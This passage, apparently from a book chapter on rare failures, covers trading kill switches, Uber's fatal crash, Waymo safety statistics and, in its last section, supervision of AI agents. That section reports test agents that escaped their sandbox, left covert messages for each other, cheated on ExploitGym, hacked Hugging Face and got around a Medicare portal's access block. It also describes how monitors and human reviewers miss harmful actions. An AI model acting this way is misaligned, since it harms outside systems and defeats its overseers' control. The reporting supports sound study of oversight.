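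A market-wide halt, which stops all trading after a steep fall in the market, would have been even less likely to help. Knight was buying and selling different shares in nearly equal amounts, so its purchases exceeded its sales by only $350 million. Such halts are better suited to events like the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010. Kirilenko and Lo describe how the rapid automated sale of futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion set off falls that other trading programs spread from one market to another. Accenture's shares briefly traded at a penny. Investigators did not trace the crash to any single organisation's failure, so an exchange could not have ended it by disconnecting one firm.

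The Industry Working Group proposed that each exchange operate a kill switch to stop a firm whose trading was out of control. The exchange would add the firm's net purchases in some stocks to its net sales in others, instead of offsetting them. A firm with net purchases of $600 in one stock and net sales of $400 in another would have an exposure of $1,000, not $200. By this measure, Knight's exposure reached $6.65 billion. The exchange would warn the firm as it approached its limit and cut it off if it exceeded the limit.

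Limits at individual exchanges are weaker when a firm spreads its trades across several of them. With a limit of $100 million at each of ten exchanges, a firm could build up $1 billion before the last exchange disconnected it. The group therefore also suggested studying a central control at the clearing house, which settles trades from all the exchanges. Another weakness is that staff who misunderstood the problem might respond to a warning by asking for a higher limit.

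At an SEC meeting in October 2012, industry experts all supported kill switches but could not agree on a design, according to SIFMA's *SEC Roundtable on Market Technology*. SEC Chairman Mary Schapiro asked whether a blunter, simpler tool would be better. The experts wanted several layers of thresholds because they worried that a switch might be triggered at the wrong time.

Most shutdowns might be mistakes. Suppose that 200 firms trade on 250 days a year, that one of them has a runaway program each year, and that the switch wrongly disconnects a healthy firm once in 10,000 firm-days. There would be five false shutdowns for every real one. If each false shutdown cost $5 million and the switch saved $400 million in the real case, the false shutdowns would cost $25 million a year, far less than the switch saved. Because a mistaken shutdown does limited harm, traders can act on alarms that are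 usually false, which the missile officers could not do.

That reasoning fails if the false shutdowns happen at the same time. On a turbulent day, many healthy firms might reach their limits together, and exchanges would remove them when the market most needed buyers. Something similar happened in the Flash Crash. High-frequency traders bought futures for about ten minutes, until they held as much as they were willing to, then sold quickly when few others were buying. Each firm was limiting its own risk, but together they pushed prices down further. The Industry Working Group proposed adjusting the limits for overall trading volume to reduce false shutdowns on busy days. This would help, but would also let a faulty program build larger positions on those days.

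Market-wide halts carry a similar danger. Traders who expect a halt may hurry to sell before it begins, which makes the fall in prices steeper. A halt also prevents firms from completing trades meant to offset ones they have already made. A kill switch or halt that is seldom needed may have an unnoticed fault, so firms and exchanges have to test it regularly outside trading hours.

### Who bore the loss

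Knight's failure injured nobody, and its shareholders bore most of the loss. They lost 70% of their equity, and a group of other financial firms rescued the company, according to Financial Planning's *Schapiro*. Regulators let nearly all the trades stand. Schapiro said there was no good reason to spread the cost of Knight's mistakes across the market, and that the case had led other firms to consider what would happen to them in the same position. The SEC (2013) later fined Knight $12 million.

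The loss to society was probably smaller than the loss to Knight, because when Knight paid too much for a share, the seller gained. Nobody gains in this way from an oil spill or an aircraft crash. However, other investors who traded that morning got worse prices than they would have otherwise.

The damage could have spread if Knight had collapsed that day. At the time, the clearing house did not guarantee a trade until midnight at the end of the following day. Until then, the firms that had traded with Knight depended on it to pay for billions of dollars of shares it had never meant to buy.

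## Driverless cars: proving that a failure is rare

On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's cars had already driven that route about 50,000 times. This was far too little driving to show that they were as safe as human drivers, who kill someone only about once in 92 million miles. Driverless fleets have since covered enough miles to give good evidence about injuries, but evidence about deaths is still limited, and there is almost none about failures that could stop a whole fleet at once.

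### What the software detected

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's data. The car, a modified Volvo, was travelling at 44 mph when its radar first detected the woman, about 350 feet ahead and 5.6 seconds before impact.

The software classified each object as a vehicle, bicycle, pedestrian or unknown, and predicted where it would go from its earlier positions. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded those positions. It treated unknown objects as stationary, and its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing the road away from a marked crossing.

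| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
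| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The sensors worked throughout, but the software never classified the woman as a pedestrian and kept discarding the positions that would have shown her walking into the car's path.

The software predicted a collision only 1.2 seconds before the impact, and it did not brake immediately because Uber's engineers had programmed a one-second delay before any emergency braking. They worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The driver got no warning when the delay began. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the crash. Hard braking no longer could, so with 0.2 seconds left the software sounded an alarm and began to plan a gradual slowdown. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

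The car was about 73 feet from her when the delay began, and it needed about 87 feet to stop at the hardest braking the software allowed. If it had braked that hard at once, it would have hit her at roughly 18 mph. The actual reduction in speed would have been smaller, because the software also limited how quickly braking could build up. A pedestrian is much more likely to survive a slower impact, so the rule against braking merely to soften a crash removed a chance to reduce the harm.

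### The safety driver and the missing safeguards

Uber relied on a safety driver to intervene in emergencies. The driver's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, although Uber banned phone use at the wheel. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. She looked down again six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it.

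An attentive driver would probably have had time to stop. In a test under the same street lighting, a police officer driving slowly could see a colleague in similar clothes from 637 feet. That officer knew what to look for, but even half that distance would have been enough. At 45 mph, a driver who took 1.5 seconds to react and then braked as hard as the road allowed would have needed about 173 feet to stop.

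Twenty minutes earlier, the same driver had taken over within three seconds when the software sounded an alarm and handed back control. In the fatal failure, the alarm came too late, so she could have caught the problem only by watching the road. She had driven the route 73 times with the software in control. The vigilance decrement might have dulled even a conscientious driver's attention on such a trip, but much less than a television show would.

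Other drivers also broke the rule. Uber seldom checked the videos from its in-car cameras, and usually did so only after someone reported a problem. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 it found 18 drivers who had used their phones. It dismissed nine and retrained the others. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this driver's videos before the crash.

Uber had removed two other chances to prevent the crash. Until the autumn of 2017, each car carried a second employee, who recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave the driver a simpler tablet for this work and removed the second person, which let it run more cars. It also switched off Volvo's automatic emergency braking whenever its own software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's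 movements. Its system prevented the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the rest. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but a British test with a real car and a moving dummy also found that the system would avoid the crash or greatly slow the car.

The NTSB gave the driver's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. Each of Uber's decisions had a practical reason, but together they left one person as the only defence against a silent software failure. After the crash, Uber put a second employee back in each car, monitored drivers' attention as they drove, kept Volvo's braking on and removed the one-second delay. It also changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changed. In Uber's simulation, the new software braked more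 than four seconds before the original time of impact. This is evidence that Uber had fixed the known fault, but it is little evidence about faults that nobody had found.

### The 3/n bound

Uber's earlier record gave little warning. Its test cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents over about 18 months, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the Uber car. On the 11.2-mile route in Tempe, 50,000 trips came to about 560,000 miles. A fleet 100 times as deadly as human drivers would have had a 54% chance of driving that far without killing anyone.

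Earlier sections used the rule that it takes about 3N trials without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that a failure rate is below one in N. To derive it, let p be the chance of failure in one trial. If trials are independent and the chance stays the same, the probability of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the less likely a clean record becomes. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

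(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. So np is about 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

After 300 trials without a failure, the upper bound is about 1%. The exact answer is 0.99%.

The bound means that if the failure rate were higher than 3/n, a record this clean would occur less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that the rate is 3/n, or that there is a 95% chance that the rate is lower. Someone with good reasons to think that a machine is dangerous should remain worried after a record that only just meets this standard.

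### Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*. In 2013, crashes on American roads killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars were no worse, a fleet would have to drive 3 ÷ 0.0000000109, or about 275 million, miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

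One death during the test would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two would raise it to about 580 million. Proving that a fleet is safer than human drivers takes even more driving if the improvement is modest. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet with a 20% lower death rate would need about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of proving that it was safer, which would take their 100 cars about 500 years.

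| What the fleet must show | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
| Its rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles |
| A rate 20% below the human one | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles |

Injuries need far fewer miles because they are about 70 times as common as deaths.

*Driving to Safety* concluded that companies could not prove their cars were safe by test-driving them before selling them. That was right for small test fleets, but commercial service has made the mileage attainable. Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, says it now drives more than 4 million miles a week. At that rate it covers 275 million miles in about 16 months. But the cars have to be on the road to produce this evidence, so the public is taking part in the test.

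The largest mileage estimates also depend on how much safer the cars are. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that such estimates use the bell curve, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. For a fleet with an 80% lower death rate than human drivers, one of Kalra and Paddock's bell-curve formulas would require only 78 million miles to show that it was safer. That can't be right, because even a fleet with no deaths needs 275 million. An exact calculation shows that the fleet would need about 580 million miles for an 87% chance of success, which is a small fraction of the 11 billion needed to show a modest improvement.

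### Software updates and new roads

The 3/n bound assumes that every trial tests the same thing. Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to an engineers' mailing list, quotes the reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini defending the RAND argument. Strigini thinks the argument's conclusion is right, but points out that it assumes the system and its use stay the same. Driverless car companies change both the system and how it is used.

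If Waymo replaced its software every month, each version would drive about 17 million miles. Even if a version caused no deaths, the upper bound on its death rate would be about 18 per 100 million miles, 16 times the human rate. Starting again from zero after each update is too strict, since most updates leave most of the software alone and many correct known faults. But the old miles shouldn't all count in full, because an update can cause a failure in software that has run for years. This happened to Knight Capital's trading software when an update activated a function that nobody had used since 2003. How much of the old record still applies depends on what the engineers changed, so they can't work it out from mileage alone.

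Driving on new roads can raise a fleet's failure rate even if the software stays the same. If a fleet fails 50 times as often per mile in fog as in clear weather, and has driven 1% of its miles in fog, its overall failure rate is only about 1.5 times the clear-weather rate, so its record may look excellent. If the fleet moves to a city where 20% of its miles are in fog, its overall rate will be about seven times what it was.

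The company can limit this problem by expanding slowly and reporting each kind of road and weather separately. But splitting the data this way leaves fewer miles in each category. Waymo reported in June 2026 that its cars had had no crashes causing serious or fatal injuries in Atlanta, and that human drivers would have had about 1.2 over the same distance. A fleet as dangerous as those drivers would have had a 30% chance of having none.

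### Injuries and deaths in driverless service

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), the latest peer-reviewed comparison, covers 56.7 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat. It compares Waymo's crash rates with human rates estimated from police-reported crashes and state mileage figures. The main results, as reported in eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*, were 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries, 92% fewer with pedestrians and 96% fewer at intersections.

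The company's involvement is a reason for caution, but other evidence supports the same conclusion. Streetsblog USA (2026) describes a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, which found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile. The reduction in crashes of all kinds ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, perhaps partly because police recording practices vary from place to place.

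Insurance claims avoid some of the problems with police records. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles found 92% fewer injury claims than for the general driving population. The reduction was still 90% against recent cars with modern driver-assistance systems, which suggests that little of the gap came from comparing new cars with old ones.

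Together these studies give strong evidence that Waymo's cars are involved in far fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the roads where they operate. They do not show this for other companies' cars or for roads that Waymo has avoided. The fleet drives only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped (Quartz, 2026).

The evidence about deaths is much weaker. At the national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have caused about 0.6 deaths on average over the 56.7 million miles in the peer-reviewed study. A driverless fleet that was only as safe as human drivers would therefore have had a better than even chance of causing no deaths.

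Waymo's later figures, which have not been through the same review, cover more miles. The totals for the five cities it lists add up to about 271 million miles by the end of June 2026. Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse than expected with human drivers, a 95% reduction. This implies about three such crashes instead of 58, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

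Those three or so crashes include any fatal ones. At least one person had died by then, in January 2025, when a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. At the national rate, about three people would die over 271 million miles. A fleet as deadly as human drivers could plausibly have one, two or three deaths over that distance, so the deaths alone cannot yet show that Waymo is safer. The national rate is also a rough benchmark because it includes motorcycles and fast rural roads.

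Even so, Waymo's cars probably reduce deaths. Alcohol was a factor in 41% of fatal American crashes, according to Kalra and Paddock, and a driverless car has no driver who could be drunk. Most things that prevent serious injuries should also prevent deaths. But this inference from injuries to deaths could be wrong if the software had a rare fault that seldom caused minor crashes but killed people when it occurred. Similarly, no one could tell from airlines' good record how badly a crew might respond to blocked speed sensors.

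### When the calculation itself may be wrong

Because road testing is so slow, companies also calculate risks from the failure rates of components. If a camera, a radar and a laser scanner each miss a pedestrian once in 1,000 encounters, and they fail independently, all three will miss the same pedestrian only once in a billion encounters. But this calculation leaves out failures in the software that interprets the sensors' data. In Tempe, the sensors detected the pedestrian, and a fault in that software led to her death.

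In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg argued that when a calculated probability is tiny, most of the real risk may lie in the chance that the calculation is wrong. They discussed safety arguments about the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva that some people feared might destroy the Earth. Their argument applies to any calculation of a very small risk. It splits the probability of an accident into two parts:

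P(accident) = P(sound) × P(accident | sound) + P(flawed) × P(accident | flawed)

Here "sound" and "flawed" describe the safety argument. A flaw might be a false theory, a model that omits something important or an arithmetic mistake.

If an argument puts the risk of an accident at one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed and a one-in-a-thousand risk of an accident if it is, the overall risk is about one in a million.

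| Safety argument | Chance | Risk of an accident in that case | Contribution to total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.999 | 1 in a billion | About 1 in a billion |
| Flawed | 0.001 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |

The total risk is about one in a million, 1,000 times the claimed risk, and 99.9% of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. Refining the calculation until it gave one in a trillion would hardly change the total. If independent reviewers cut the chance of a flaw to one in 10,000, the total would fall to about one in 10 million. Money for reducing the risk is therefore better spent on the review than on refining the calculation.

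The result depends heavily on two numbers that are hard to estimate. A flawed argument can still reach a true conclusion, and many flaws are harmless. If the risk were one in a billion even when the argument was flawed, the possibility of a flaw would make no difference. The result therefore shows that anyone who claims a risk of one in a billion must also explain why a serious mistake is extremely unlikely, or why a mistake would not matter much. It doesn't prove that the real risk is one in a million.

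A record of safe operation can help with this, because it does not depend on the calculation. If the machine has completed 300,000 independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is one in 100,000. Using this bound as the risk if the argument is flawed, instead of one in 1,000, lowers the total to about one in 90 million. This figure is rough, because it uses an upper bound as if it were a known risk. But it shows why engineers should want both kinds of evidence, even when the record is much too short to confirm a risk of one in a billion by itself.

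### Correlated failure in the San Francisco power cut

A record of miles driven is weakest as evidence about correlated failures, which strike many cars together. If 1,000 cars each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of stalling in any hour, and they stall independently, the chance that ten or more stall in a given hour is about one in 9 million. If a single shared cause produces every stall, all 1,000 stall together about once every six weeks.

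On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, according to Tech Newsday's *Waymo suspends San Francisco robotaxi service after power outage* (2025). Traffic lights went dark across large parts of the city. Waymo's cars stopped at junctions and blocked streets, and the company suspended its service.

Waymo had prepared its cars for traffic lights that lose power. The software treats a junction with failed lights as one where every driver must stop and take turns, and the cars crossed more than 7,000 of these junctions that day. But the software sometimes sends a remote employee a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) quotes the company as saying that the power cut caused a "concentrated spike" in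 these requests. The employees could not answer them quickly enough, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

Some stalled cars also blocked others. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, observed that clearing such a jam may require moving certain cars first. Remote staff who deal with each car separately might not see which ones.

An example with invented figures shows how quickly remote help can break down. Ten employees each take one minute to answer a request, so together they can answer 600 an hour. On an ordinary day, 1,000 cars each ask for help once every ten hours, which makes 100 requests an hour and leaves the employees idle most of the time. During a power cut, each moving car asks once every half hour. If all the cars kept moving, they would make 2,000 requests an hour. Instead, the queue would grow until about 700 cars were standing still, each waiting about 70 minutes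 for an answer.

Recovery fails in this example because the company hired enough employees to handle requests that arrive independently, and a shared cause made the requests arrive together. The employees are as attentive and skilled as before. Hiring enough for the worst day would take more than three times as many employees, nearly all of whom would have little to do on other days. A company could instead reduce the number of requests, or withdraw its cars before the queue grows.

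Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the event looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. This seems fair, since the individual cars handled most dark junctions and stopping is usually safe for one car when its software cannot determine how to proceed. But stopping can be dangerous when hundreds of cars do it together. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raised the possibility of hundreds of stationary cars in the streets during an earthquake, flood or fire. The power cut also disrupted mobile phone networks, which remote help depends on. Missy Cummings of George Mason University said that regulators should set rules for how companies use remote help.

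Waymo's millions of miles of driving gave little warning of this, because only citywide emergencies would have tested for it, and there had been very few. The same limit applies to anything worse. Five years of service without a fleet-wide disaster would show, with 95% confidence, only that such disasters happen no more than once every 20 months on average. A larger fleet would accumulate miles faster, but it would need just as many years to show that these disasters are rare, and a shared failure would affect more cars.

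Waymo responded by updating the software across its fleet to handle power cuts better, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025). Cars that share software can all fail in the same way, but a company can also correct them all at once, whereas human drivers would each have had to learn the lesson separately. A mistake in the correction would also reach every car.

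## AI agents in 2026: supervising thousands of systems at once

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own agents until nine days after it began. Waymo's remote staff received requests from the cars that needed help, but an AI agent that goes wrong usually keeps working without asking for help, and its supervisors may have thousands of other agents to watch.

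People are also poor at checking what agents do. In an experiment published that August, testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. Developers are therefore having software do more of the checking. This will probably stop more harmful actions, but people will get less practice at spotting the ones the software misses.

### What an agent is and what its supervisor does

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages to other agents. A chatbot asked about a faulty program suggests a correction, while an agent can open the files, change the code, run the tests and keep trying until they pass. Software engineering made up nearly half of the agent actions Anthropic sampled from customers who build on its Claude models.

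*Human control of AI systems* (Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo, 2024) describes supervision as five steps: planning a task, instructing the machine, monitoring it, intervening when necessary and learning from the result. A pilot does much the same with an autopilot, but supervises only one aircraft and has a colleague alongside. One person can start dozens of AI agents, and a company can run thousands.

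An agent's work is also harder to judge. A pilot can compare the altitude on a display with the assigned altitude in a second. Someone checking 2,000 lines of new code has to understand what the code should do, which may take as long as writing it. Agents can also work for a long time between checks. In Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, most stretches of uninterrupted work last under a minute. But the longest stretches have grown, with the 99.9th percentile rising from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. A user who comes back after 45 minutes must work out what has happened, as Bainbridge's operators must when they take over from an automatic controller.

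An agent's supervisor has an advantage over a pilot, because most software work can stop while somebody reads the record of what the agent did, whereas an aircraft has to keep flying. For most agents, noticing a failure is therefore harder than finding time to respond to it.

Tsamados and his colleagues doubt that supervision suits modern AI. They describe a cycle in which skill decay and complacency lead operators to intervene badly, and their organisation responds by automating more. They prefer teaming, in which people and machines adjust the division of work as they go. Claude Code does some of this, stopping to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, though Anthropic warns that it may not stop at the right moments. Teaming also takes a person's time, so it works better for someone with one agent than for a company with thousands.

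### Why rare per action is not rare in total

Suppose a company runs 30,000 agents, each agent takes 100 actions an hour, and one action in a million is harmful. Together the agents take 3 million actions an hour, of which three are harmful. That makes 72 harmful actions a day and about 26,000 a year.

A user running one of these agents for 2,000 hours a year would see a harmful action about once every five years, so most users would reasonably conclude from experience that the agent was safe. Most harmful actions would be minor. If one in 10,000 were a disaster, the fleet would cause two or three disasters a year, while a single user could expect one every 50,000 years.

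People could not check all of this by hand. If each check took ten seconds, the company would need about 8,300 people on duty at all times. Each would see a harmful action about once every 17 months of full-time work, and the baggage-screening experiments suggest that they would often miss it.

Software could do most of the sorting. Suppose a monitoring program flags 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags one harmless action in 1,000. It would raise about 3,000 alarms an hour, which nine people could review. Only about one alarm in 1,100 would be real, so the reviewers would face the same problem as the missile-warning officers. But each reviewer would now see a real case about every three hours, which would make it much easier to stay attentive. The program would still miss about seven harmful actions a day that nobody would be looking for.

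A company could instead have people check only irreversible actions. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the actions in its sample, such as emailing a customer, were irreversible. In the invented fleet that would be 24,000 actions an hour, enough to occupy 67 reviewers. But this approach could miss a serious breach made up of many steps that each look harmless.

These averages also don't show correlated failures. Copies of one model share its faults, and agents that can communicate may pass a harmful method to one another. An average of three harmful actions an hour could then consist of months with very few, followed by thousands in a weekend.

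### How long it took to notice the Hugging Face attack

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to see what its models could do. It had intended the agents to work separately and without internet access.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report describe how, during earlier training runs in May, agents began leaving messages for one another on an internal service that supplied them with software. By 26 May some had also reached the internet. OpenAI then had several chances to understand the problem.

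| Date | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board and the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July response did not learn how significant this was |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to the message board and an ExploitGym test | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | Responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the internal service | They took the service offline and removed the weaknesses they had found; cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July |
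| 17 July | OpenAI learned of the attack that Hugging Face had announced the day before | It asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's own network | It stopped the tests and by 20 July had linked the activity to Hugging Face |

On 8 July, one day after the tests resumed, agents reached the internet again and set up a new message board. They broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI found that the agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and obtained passwords and a limited amount of internal data. OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July and reported no effect on its own customers' data.

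People noticed the agents' behaviour about six weeks before the attack but did not understand what it meant. As at Knight Capital, staff repaired the fault they could see and let the system continue. An alert about activity outside the attack on Hugging Face finally exposed the agents. Without it, OpenAI might have taken even longer to discover them. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation who said that OpenAI noticed only after others had contained the threat and alerted the FBI.

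The agents went from running commands on one server to controlling several groups of servers in under 13 hours. Their supervisors took much longer to shut them down. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had stopped all work using that family of models. It then found another copy, which it shut down on 29 July.

OpenAI traced much of the behaviour to tasks the agents could not solve. None of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. Many agents had already got the answer by cheating, but they kept attacking Hugging Face because public information about the test suggested that the answer alone would not earn full marks. OpenAI's version required only the answer, so the attack did not improve their scores. A time limit on each task, set beforehand as Knight should have set its trading limits, might have stopped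 many of the agents without anyone having to foresee the attack.

Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, also investigated, but Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July. The account of the missed warnings in May and June therefore depends mainly on OpenAI, although outside advisers checked its key findings and the company had little reason to claim mistakes it hadn't made.

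### The Medicare portal and other breaches

An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The agent was researching spending on medicines in an internal test, without the usual safeguards of a public model. When a statistics portal run by Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, blocked its access to some data, the agent found a way around the block.

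Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the dates from emails and messages that a minister released to parliament on 23 November.

| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaches the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI has recorded the breach internally | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public mailbox for security tips | 83 |
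| 11 September | The agency that runs Medicare reads the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Its security team confirms the weakness | 88 |
| 24 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announces the breach | 97 |

OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of past test and training runs after the Hugging Face attack. The company said it spent the time between finding the breach and reporting it validating the facts, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The Australian government had not detected the breach, and OpenAI's email reporting it took nine days after arriving to reach the prime minister's office. The engineers' warnings before Three Mile Island were also held up in organisations that could have acted on them.

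The harm was small. The agent read internal files and non-public health statistics, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, calling the impact "relatively minor".

*Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and Meta have also disclosed cases in which their agents accessed outside systems. According to ITPro, OpenAI had revealed six other cases of AI agents misbehaving the week before the Medicare announcement.

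There may be other cases that nobody has disclosed. Nolan (2026) reports that a group of OpenAI agents took over a German wiki earlier in the year, and that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters reported it.

The attack on Hugging Face and the Medicare breach resemble the precursors that nuclear engineers study, and they are valuable for the same reason. Neither was a high-consequence accident. The most worrying thing they share is how long the people responsible took to notice or to tell those affected. An agent destroying data instead of copying it could have done great harm in that time.

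### Why the tests give no rate for ordinary use

The number of incidents divided by the number of test runs is a poor estimate of the risk of using an agent, because the tests differed from ordinary use. OpenAI had weakened the safeguards, and the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was a research prototype, trained to be persistent, that the company never planned to release. The ExploitGym tasks also involved breaking into software and might have no solution, and few customers give agents tasks of either kind.

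The rate of serious incidents in ordinary use could be higher or lower than the rate in tests. Suppose a company finds ten serious incidents in a billion test runs, or one in 100 million. If its ordinary safeguards would have stopped 99% of them, the rate falls to one in 10 billion. If the company's review found only one incident in five, the rate rises fivefold. Nobody can convert a test result into a rate for ordinary use without measuring such factors. Ordinary use also has dangers that a test may lack, such as users who give an agent their passwords or criminals who hide instructions for agents in web pages.

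Incidents are also difficult to count. Many agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face by sharing methods and passwords. An analyst could count it as one incident or as hundreds of failed runs.

Agents have caused trouble in ordinary use. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the government's cybersecurity agency, describes an assistant that, without its user's approval, booked gym classes further ahead than the gym allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. It could not undo the removal. One case is enough to show that agents can do this outside a laboratory, but not to estimate how often they do.

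The tests are much better evidence of what agents can do and how well a developer's monitoring works. Weakened safeguards do not explain why responders who had found the message board in June let the test continue.

### How closely people check agents

Claude Code originally asked users to approve each action by default, though they could turn the requests off. In Anthropic's February study, users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

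Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users, so they may not have become complacent. Anthropic infers that they had moved from approving every step to watching and stepping in when needed. That is plausible, but the figures do not measure whether they stepped in at the right times. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing information or corrections (32%), and another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who keep using a product for 750 sessions may also have trusted it more from the start.

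Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the requests they receive. This figure alone is weak evidence about how well users review requests, because even a perfect reviewer would approve almost everything if only one action in a million were harmful.

The same article describes an experiment that tested how well people catch dangerous commands. Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. At one point in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of an ordinary request. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

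| | Automatic check refused | Automatic check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If the company had used both the testers and the automatic check, and blocked any command that either refused, it would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than with the automatic check alone. The testers refused 15% of the commands that the check caught but only 5% of those it missed, so a calculation that assumed the two failed independently would have overstated how much the testers added.

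Anthropic was testing its own product and has a commercial interest in agents that stop less often. The testers also had no code of their own to lose, so programmers on real projects might look more carefully. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, and the commands were meant to be obvious. The fall during a session also fits decades of research on monitoring. The figures may not carry over exactly to real work, but the large gap between people and software is probably real for dangers the software can recognise.

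Anthropic made the automatic check the default for most individual and small-team users of Claude Code on 14 August. In October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. The check blocks actions that seem risky, and the agent then tries another approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve each action. A user who has approved nothing for hours then has to start judging commands right after the agent has proposed several risky-looking ones. The pilots of flight 447 had to take control in similar circumstances, although a Claude Code user can take as long as needed to read a command.

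Evidence from real use also favours the automatic check, but less strongly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not clearly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. Users chose which mode to work in, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Anthropic also used an AI model to grade the harm.

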